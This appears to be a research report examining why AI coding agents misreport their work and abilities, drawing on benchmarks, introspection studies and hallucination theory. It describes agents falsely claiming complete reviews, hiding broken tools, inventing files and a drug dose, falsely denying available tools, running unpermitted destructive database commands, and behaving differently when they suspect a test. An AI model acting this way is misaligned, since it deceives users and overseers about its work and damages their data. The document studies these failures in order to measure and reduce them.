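OverclaimBench wasn't meant to represent everyday work. The researchers designed the jobs largely by trial and error, testing them on Claude Opus, and found that smaller and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The results therefore describe long, tedious reviews, and they may be biased against Claude because the jobs were developed on a Claude model.

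Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues had Opus 4.8 judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. In most of the others, its verdicts varied between an explicit claim and an unmentioned gap, which affects the 52.8% figure but not the 80.4%. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a judge that misreads a phrase may well misread it all eight times. The judge also belongs to the same family as the model with the lowest misleading rate, so it could favor that model. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with human ones would help with both problems.

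The finding that agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs doesn't depend on the judge. The rule for counting a file as touched also favours the agents. In 18% of the runs where agents touched every file, they had read less than half of the lines. In one proof review, Sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after receiving 57% of the lines, and the run counted as complete.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because the researchers are withholding the files to keep them out of future training data. They plan to give vetted researchers access.

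### The developers' own measurements

Anthropic and OpenAI also look for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in system cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to admit failure on impossible tasks, and its own tests showed a large improvement. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which came later, still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 94%. One possible reason is that the training used impossible tasks, while every job in OverclaimBench could be done. An agent may learn to report an obstacle without learning to report that it stopped early.

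The newest results are encouraging but less specific. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so their number could halve without false reports becoming rarer.

Developers' tests may also become harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If agents report more carefully when they suspect a test, measured rates of false reports will be lower than the rates in real use.

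### Broken tools and missing files

Another way to test an agent's honesty is to make the job impossible and see whether it reports the obstacle. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, did this with 200 tasks and 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide failures from their managers, and defined it as

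Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, τ is the full record of what the agent did and R is its final report. The function Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition therefore holds when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. Despite the name, it doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The table shows how often agents hid the problem, as judged by GPT-5.

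| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was disabled | Not mentioning the failure | 63% | 63% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Not mentioning the gap | 76% | 75% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was beside it | Silently using the other file | 54% | 43% |
| The agent had no download tool | Not mentioning the failed download | 72% | 73% |
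| The file to download didn't exist | Not mentioning the failed download | 61% | 0% |

In the two download tasks, agents often wrote the missing file themselves. They passed off an invented file as the real one in 22% of cases when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the file didn't exist. The researchers excused any agent that gave even a hint that its file was synthetic. GPT-5 frequently created such files but labelled them as synthetic.

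In several cases, the record shows that the agent had detected the failure. One agent was looking for a patient's dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log contains the line "Dose found: None". It then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ignorance can't explain that answer, because the agent's context already showed that there was no dose in the file.

The instructions were part of the problem. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to write "I couldn't open the file". When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models with the worst results, the rates of hidden failures fell from 88% to 48%, from 95% to 73% and from 88% to 53%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still hid 25% to 50% of failures.

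*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. After a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the instructions. Agents reported the failure honestly when the tool's response was marked as a failure, and most of the fabrication came from agents that had to work it out for themselves. Dishonest answers fell by a factor of about ten when the instructions included one extra sentence naming a failure state.

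This would mean that many false reports come from missing information after all. If a broken database query returns an empty list with no error message, the agent can't easily tell whether the database has failed or has no matching records. But the clarity of the signals doesn't explain everything, because many of the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' experiment did return error messages. The fixed answer formats and the choice of models may also account for some of the difference between the two studies.

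### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents behave outside experiments, using 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. The same model then checked these candidates and discarded nearly half as poorly supported. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200 from the 16,118 remaining episodes.

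Agents misreported the state of their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, typically by announcing success too early. This was the third most common category, after violating the developer's explicit instructions (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%). An episode could belong to more than one category.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one, even if each occurred in a different session. However, the study could only count false reports that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation.

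Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved false reports rose, while episodes overall became less frequent. False reports may therefore also have become rarer, but more slowly than faults such as broken code. For 48% of the false reports, Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the conversation.

They also found some false denials of ability, which they classified as instruction violations. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had Playwright, a browser-control tool that can take them. Others refused to use particular language models that were available, apparently because their knowledge of which models existed was out of date.

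### Eleven ways to get a work report wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked more closely at what the false reports contained. (This is a different team from the one that trained models to assess their own abilities.) They started with 1,221 of the false reports that Tang and colleagues had identified, so the two studies aren't independent. They kept the cases in which the agent, when challenged by a user, admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported. They then excluded claims that the records couldn't settle and sorted the remaining 339 into eleven subtypes under four headings.

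| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | Incomplete work reported as complete; conditions the work doesn't handle; a partial result taken as proof that the whole thing works |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | Wrong quantities; wrong account of actions; wrong account of check results |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | Unsupported causes; incorrect rules |
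| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version |

A few claims belong to more than one category, so the column adds up to slightly more than 339.

The misreported observations are the clearest cases of an agent contradicting its record. For example, one agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, although the directory listing showed 10.

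Many of the overstated successes are harder to classify. One agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the real program should start normally, but it still hung. Nothing in the record contradicted the agent at the time, because nobody had yet tried the real program. The agent was overconfident about its work, much like the agents that overestimated their patches in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

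To find out how common these claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one work report from each. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more. The sample doesn't depend on user complaints, so it includes errors that Tang and colleagues would have missed. But the sessions come from developers who chose to publish them, and Yang and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate for the whole collection.

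They also built a detector that runs on GPT-6 Astra and gave it each report together with the record up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were indeed unfaithful. When the researchers gave Astra the same material and simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. (The accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in this comparison were unfaithful.)

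So the evidence needed to question most of these claims was available before the agent wrote its report. That makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but not by as much as it might seem. Astra may be more capable than the agents that wrote the reports, and it was looking for errors while they were trying to finish a job. Some of the claims were also unsupported rather than false, and for those the record would have shown only that the agent didn't know whether they were true.

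### Faulty technical explanations

The Replit agent's statement that rollback didn't cover databases most resembles the 42 faulty technical explanations. In 25 of them, an agent presented a possible cause as an established one. For instance, a subagent investigating silent audio in an app suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. In the final report, the main agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated it as the cause.

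The other 17, or 5% of all the claims, were incorrect rules about how a tool or program behaves. One user asked why a code-conversion tool called Fractor hadn't printed its usual closing message. The agent said that Fractor doesn't print the message in a dry run, a trial that leaves the files unchanged. The user then produced dry-run output containing the message.

Lemkin refuted the Replit agent in the same way. A rule like this can easily become a claim of impossibility, because "this tool never does that" implies that trying is pointless.

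The study doesn't show how many of the 17 rules had that effect. It also includes general explanations of how a tool works only if they are findings about a specific problem in the agent's task, so it would miss some claims that something is impossible.

Another difference from the false claims in OverclaimBench is that the evidence against these rules came from users, not from the agent's own record. In OverclaimBench, Sonnet 5's record showed that it had touched one proof out of 240. The dry run that disproved the rule about Fractor came from the user, and the successful rollback came from Lemkin. An agent can be wrong about a tool without contradicting anything in its own record, so ignorance remains a serious explanation for false claims that something can't be done.

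## Is the cause ignorance?

Ignorance alone may explain some false claims about capability, since a model can't correctly report a fact it never received, except by luck. Products change every few weeks, but a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change after the developer finishes training. To judge whether ignorance explains a claim, we need to know where the model could have gotten the right answer.

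### Where a model could learn what it can do

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, "Can this platform restore the database I deleted?" The platform can, using a feature added two months ago.

The agent may have learned something relevant from its training text, but that text is older than the model, so it mostly describes earlier AI systems and software. The restore feature may not appear in it at all. A slightly newer model may have been trained on a few pages about the feature and thousands that describe rollbacks as covering only code, so it could still give the old answer.

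Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant, which includes how it describes itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as a fact that a model probably gets from this training or from its instructions. The paper adds that a model could learn that it is bad at three-digit multiplication from enough negative feedback on its answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that a model may correctly call itself "transformer-based" (the transformer is the standard design for language models) without having inspected its own architecture.

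A model's description of itself can be right in one product and wrong in another. Anthropic trained the models behind Replit's agent, but Replit chose the agent's tools and database. If a developer trains a model to write "I can't open your files", the sentence will be true in a chat window without tools but false in any product that adds a file reader.

The harness can correct this by putting current information in the context. But a list of tools covers only what the agent can call, and a restore feature may be a button for the user, as Lemkin's rollback was. An agent that finds no restore tool on its list may conclude that nobody can restore the database. The agent's instructions may also predate the feature.

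Replit's chief executive said its agent lacked the right documents, but Replit's *July 4, 2025* (2025), the release notes from a week before Lemkin started, lists web search as a feature of the agent. If search was switched on in his project, the agent could have found the answer in the public guide to rollbacks but didn't look.

Finally, the agent could test the rollback by creating a small table, saving a checkpoint, deleting the table and rolling back. On a live system, though, a rollback could wipe out newer data, so an agent may have good reason not to experiment. A failed attempt can also mislead the agent, for example if the real obstacle was a missing permission. Even a clear result is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it.

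### Predicting its own answers

All of this information comes from outside the model. A model couldn't learn through introspection how long a hosting company keeps deleted data, but it might learn how good it is at repairing databases, or that its answer about rollbacks is a guess.

Binder and colleagues tested for introspection by asking models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

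The researchers trained one model, M1, on thousands of such questions about itself, then trained a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. If M1 relied only on the training examples, M2 should have predicted M1 about equally well, but it did worse. On kinds of task neither model had trained on, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Training on more examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

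The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had changed at least partly along with its behaviour.

The limits of the result matter more for claims about capability. Before the special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed their most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't predict the length of their own responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts (74.5% versus 76.5%). The training also didn't consistently improve the models' results on other tests of self-knowledge.

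Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulation. To predict the second character of its response, for example, it would work out internally what it would write and then read off that character. That would explain why it fails on longer responses, which it can't work out in a single internal pass. Repairing a database takes far more steps than writing a film review, so a model probably can't simulate the repair to predict whether it would succeed.

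Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that M1 may have beaten M2 only because the two models were so different. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another, so its own tendencies are a better guide to its behaviour than the other model's are. To control for this, they included pairs of nearly identical models, some differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

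They also chose a subject where they could measure what a model "knows" without asking it. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference between a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical one S₂ is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

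None of this appeared in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models predicted similar models better, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, gave the same result. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

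The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues didn't. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simulation would give a model the advantage Binder and colleagues found, because a model can run its own computation better than any other model can, without forming any representation of its own states.

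Confidence is closer to what an agent needs when someone asks about a rollback. Binder and colleagues report that Kadavath and colleagues had earlier tested whether a model is better than other models at predicting which questions it can answer, with mixed but generally positive results. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report, let a model answer each question or pass it to a teammate, rather than asking it to describe itself. The score measured how well the model's choices matched the questions it had got right and wrong earlier, with 1 being perfect and 0 meaning no relationship. Most models did significantly better than 0, but the best reached only 0.32, and part of that may come from surface cues such as question length.

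### Noticing a planted concept

In *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025), Anthropic tried to test introspection more directly by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and asking the model whether it detected the change.

Lindsey, who ran the experiments, found a pattern of activity for a concept such as "dust" by recording Claude's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text.

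Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location. The commercial models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials with nothing injected. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the result wasn't just a general bias towards "yes".

The model failed far more often than it succeeded. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey warns that the model may invent details in its successful reports, such as a claim that the thought feels "overly intense", because the experiment verifies only that the model detected the injection and named the concept.

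Several studies in 2026 repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found the effect. In a summary, Macar, a co-first author, reports modest detection rates and no false alarms. The ability first appears when a model is trained as an assistant. This replication isn't fully independent, since Lindsey advised the team. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, argues that models can tell that something is wrong but can't reliably identify the concept.

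Singh and colleagues question whether the models are detecting an injection. Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so a model that noticed anything unusual would pass. Singh's team added trials that left the activations alone but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

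This doesn't refute the result for Claude, because only Anthropic can alter that model's activations. Opus 4.1 also had to name "dust", which takes more than noticing something odd. But this does weaken the idea that a model must monitor itself to pass the test. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could also pass by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large.

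Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy it is to detect a change to a model's activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model, and asked it which sentence they had altered. By the end of its general training, before any training as an assistant, the model was right 89.6% of the time. A simple classifier reading the model's activations scored 99.1%. Even before the model had any training, the classifier scored 37.2%, which is better than chance. The alteration leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report it without any broad ability to examine its own workings. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered the activations six layers later.

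No model in these experiments was asked what it could do. Detecting a foreign pattern one time in five is remarkable for a program that nobody designed to do it, but it is far less than noticing that its knowledge of a database feature is out of date.

### How Claude says it adds

A model's account of how it does something can also come from people's written explanations of how they do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. They found two sets of internal steps running in parallel, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

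Other models don't seem to add in the schoolbook way either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, using a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm.

Claude was right that it could add but wrong about how it did so. That mistake still makes ignorance a more plausible cause of misreported capabilities. The training text contains many explanations of how people carry the 1, but none of how this model adds. If a model's answer to "How did you do that?" comes from descriptions of people, its answer to "Can you do that?" may too. The model would then tend to overrate itself at tasks that people find easy, though the addition experiment didn't test this.

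### What ignorance explains well

Ignorance is most convincing as an explanation for claims about products. Most sources the agent could use for its answer can be missing or outdated, and introspection can't replace them. Ignorance could explain the Replit agent's outdated statement about rollback and the refusals to use available language models that Tang and colleagues found.

Ignorance also explains why models both understate and overstate their abilities. Software usually gains features, so a model with outdated knowledge tends to deny abilities it has or say that possible tasks are impossible. A model that lacks information about its limits claims abilities it doesn't have. Lee explained the assistants that offered to call the police this way.

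Ignorance is a weaker explanation for why the model doesn't say "I don't know". An agent that has no information about a restore feature could write that it isn't sure and suggest checking the documentation. Models have some ability to recognize such cases, since they usually do somewhat better than chance when deciding whether to skip a question or predicting whether they will succeed.

Outdated knowledge explains a confident error better than missing knowledge does. If a model has learned from thousands of consistent pages that rollbacks don't affect databases, it has no reason to be uncertain, and we would expect a confident answer even if it reports its confidence faithfully. Outdated knowledge doesn't explain the Replit agent's other claim, that it had destroyed every version of the database.

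Ignorance is the weakest explanation when the model had the answer in its context, as it did for many of the false claims in OverclaimBench. If failing to use that information also counted as ignorance, the word would cover every possible mistake, and no evidence could count against the explanation.

### Supplying the missing fact

If ignorance caused a false claim, giving the model the missing fact should correct it. An agent with the sentence "A rollback also restores the database" in its context should stop telling users that their data is gone. A model should also make many more mistakes about features launched after its training data ends than about older ones.

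*Fabrication After Tool Failure* comes close to testing the first prediction. Its agents were honest about clearly marked failures, which supports ignorance as the cause. Adding a sentence that named a failure state also helped, but that result is harder to interpret, because an agent can learn from such a sentence that "the tool failed" is an acceptable answer, but not whether this tool has failed.

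*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do something later but have no means of doing it. One remedy it tests is a "capability card", a block of text in the agent's instructions. The card lists the tools that make later action possible, such as one for scheduling a task, and states that the agent can't act after its reply unless it calls one of them now. It also contains orders, including "Never promise a later action you have not scheduled".

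Combining facts with orders makes sense as a remedy, but it is a flawed test of ignorance, because an agent that knew its limits all along might also stop making promises once its instructions forbade them. A fairer test would give one group of agents the facts, another the orders and a third both. *Empty Commitments* includes a version without the rule, which allows part of this comparison. It also measures how often agents with the card turn down requests they could have met, because the card could have replaced false promises with false denials, which are also errors.

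Giving a model information about itself doesn't always improve its reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), another study of injected concepts, researchers gave some models a document with information relevant to introspection. The document improved the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Reporting an injected concept is a strange task, and a plain fact about a database should be easier to use. Still, the result is a reason to measure whether added information helps.

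For the Replit claim, researchers could run the deletion test suggested earlier on copies of the agent with no documentation, copies that could search for it, and copies with the relevant page in their context. If only the copies with no documentation got it wrong, ignorance would be a good explanation. If the copies that could search also got it wrong without searching, the problem would be a failure to check. And if the copies with the page in context still said the data was gone, ignorance couldn't be the cause.

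## Is the cause hallucination?

On the hallucination account, an agent with no information about a restore feature says flatly that the data is gone because training has made it good at producing plausible statements and bad at withholding them when it has no grounds for them. Ignorance doesn't explain why the agent makes this claim instead of saying that it doesn't know.

The best-known version of this account comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The paper explains such answers in two steps, one for each stage of training.

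### Errors from learning to predict text

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces what they call a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They do this by treating the model as a judge. They imagine a mixture of true statements from the training text and random false ones, half of each, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of the model's own output that is false then satisfies

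error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which this kind of training keeps small. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. A model that misjudges 10% of such statements should therefore produce errors in roughly 20% of its output or more.

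Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because the text mentions capitals often.

Some facts about products are arbitrary, like birthdays, and can't be inferred from a pattern. For example, a hosting company's name doesn't indicate whether it keeps deleted data for seven days or thirty. But the Replit agent's claim that rollback didn't cover databases was a different kind of error, because it followed an outdated pattern.

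Whether a model is hallucinating when it repeats an outdated manual depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. In that framework, a fact is anything the source of the training text could contain, so the model isn't hallucinating. Under this report's definition, it may be hallucinating if it could have checked and didn't.

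The proof covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise wrote "I don't know". So they need a second argument to explain why assistants, which are base models that developers have trained further, still guess.

### Why guessing pays

Students guess in exams that give no marks for a blank, and most tests of language models are marked the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some made-up details.

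*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess.

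Human ratings may also push models toward confident answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and the software that developers train to imitate those ratings learns the same preference.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

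p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 3, it is 75%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that rollback is impossible. The table shows its expected score for each reply.

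| Reply | No penalty (c = 0) | Penalty of 3 (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Rollback is impossible" | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| "Rollback is possible" | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the agent scores better on average by claiming that rollback is impossible, even though that is unlikely, than by saying "I don't know." If each wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, "I don't know" is the best reply, because the agent is less than 75% sure of either answer.

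But an agent trying to get the highest score would say that rollback was possible if wrong answers carried no penalty. The scoring rule explains why a model answers at all, but not why it picks the pessimistic answer. An answer the model considers 30% likely could be its best guess only if the question had more than two possible answers, such as which of several recovery methods would work.

A single penalty for both errors is also unrealistic. A user who believes a model's false claim that a rollback is impossible may lose the database for good, while one who tries a rollback that doesn't work may lose only a few minutes. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the situation, and note that a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry does more harm than a made-up acronym.

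### Does stating the penalty help?

As a remedy, they propose the "open rubric", a test question that includes the rules for scoring the answer. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), all four models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than if it had declined every question.

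Moon then ran a closer test on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The added wording therefore affected how often the models declined far more than the stakes did.

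The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. So Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked them to either give it or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models did at least respond to the threshold. Moon's results are also stronger evidence against the remedy than against the diagnosis. A model shaped by years of tests that didn't penalise wrong answers might well ignore a penalty mentioned in a prompt. Changing what training rewards can have a large effect, at least in situations close to the training, as it did when OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that tasks were impossible.

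*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that even a well-designed scoring rule, which rewards a model for answering only when it is likely to be right, doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate how likely that is.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words, and has no representation of its own knowledge and no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. If so, hallucination is built into the design and no scoring rule could remove it. As evidence, they cite their "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a store of facts and blocks any that fail, which prevented every false answer in their tests.

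That shows that an outside check works when the checker has the facts, but there is also evidence that something inside a model can do part of the checking. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let GPT-4o decline questions and compared its choices with a confidence measure based on the probabilities it gave to different answers. It declined more often when this confidence was lower. It went from mostly declining to mostly answering at about 77% confidence, although nobody had given it a threshold.

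### The mechanism for declining

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found part of such a mechanism by tracing the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified a set of features, or patterns of activity, that lead the model to decline a question. These features are active by default, but others respond to familiar names and suppress them, which lets the model answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model and confirmed their effect by altering them, though only in English.

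A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a user asks for. Suppose a user asks for the title of a well-known scientist's first paper, which the model has never learned. Lindsey and colleagues would expect the model to guess, because the familiar name switches off its tendency to decline.

The same thing could happen with a question about a product. A coding model has seen the words "Replit", "rollback" and "database" many times, and their familiarity might keep it from declining to answer even though it knows nothing about a feature launched two months earlier. The opposite failure, a false denial, could happen if a company gives its email connector an unusual name. The model might not recognise the name, so it would still decline by default and write that it has no such tool. Both examples are inferences, because the research on familiar names didn't test claims about tools or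 recovery features.

A later experiment comes closer to a false denial. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no role, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3. The preschool role had strengthened the features behind "I don't know".

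A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed to the refusal. It was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the "child" was willing to answer. When Kauvar switched it on for 25, the child became more likely to refuse. This suggests that a model could deny an ability because a task looks hard, whatever its real chances of success. However, the feature wasn't enough by itself to cause a refusal, since it was also active when the graduate student answered correctly. The result also concerns only one prompt, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

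None of this fully explains why a model would claim that something is impossible. A model declining to answer would say "I don't know whether it can be restored", whereas "It can't be restored" is an answer. If the Replit agent's tendency to decline had wrongly stayed on, the agent would have said less about the database than it did.

### Assumptions and scripts

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. "Which backup should I restore?" assumes there is a backup, and a model that accepts this will name one. OpenAI's questions about missing charts also assume that the charts are there.

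Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured the effect of a similar assumption. A request for citations implies that citations exist, but a third of the study's 900 questions were about things that no publication or court case covers. Naboulsi put the questions to 12 versions of open models, with and without a request for sources. Three were base models, and the other nine had been trained further as assistants. The request raised the rate of invented citations in the assistants but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

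The finding supports Kalai and colleagues' view that later training can make fabrication worse. But as Naboulsi acknowledges, the models may just have been following an instruction to supply sources, so the finding doesn't show that they were agreeing with anyone. A direct test for the Replit case would be to ask one copy of an agent "How do I get my data back?" and another "So it's all gone, isn't it?" An agent that goes along with assumptions would make up a recovery procedure for the first user and falsely tell the second that the data is permanently lost.

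A model can also follow the script of a familiar scene without any single question leading it. Kauvar's one-line instruction turned a correct answer into a child's "I don't know", and Lee's bar and restaurant assistants offered to call the police. A conversation about a wrecked database also has a familiar script, in which the owner accuses and the person responsible admits everything, apologises and describes the damage as total, whether or not it is.

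### "I panicked"

The Replit agent's confession fits the script well. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent confessed "when pushed", after Lemkin asked about the deletion. The PocketOS agent did much the same nine months later. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer) says the agent listed the safety rules it had broken "when asked to explain itself".

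These confessions mix claims that other evidence can check with claims that it can't.

| Part of the Replit agent's confession | What could check it |
|---|---|
| It ran database commands without permission | The log of commands and the instructions in the conversation |
| It destroyed all the production data | The database, and later the successful rollback |
| It panicked | Nothing in the conversation |

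An agent can get the first part right by rereading its context, which contains both the order to freeze the code and the command it ran. Crane's agent could have compiled its list of broken rules the same way, and so could a different model or a person with the same transcript. A confession is therefore a useful pointer to what the logs should contain, but the logs are better evidence.

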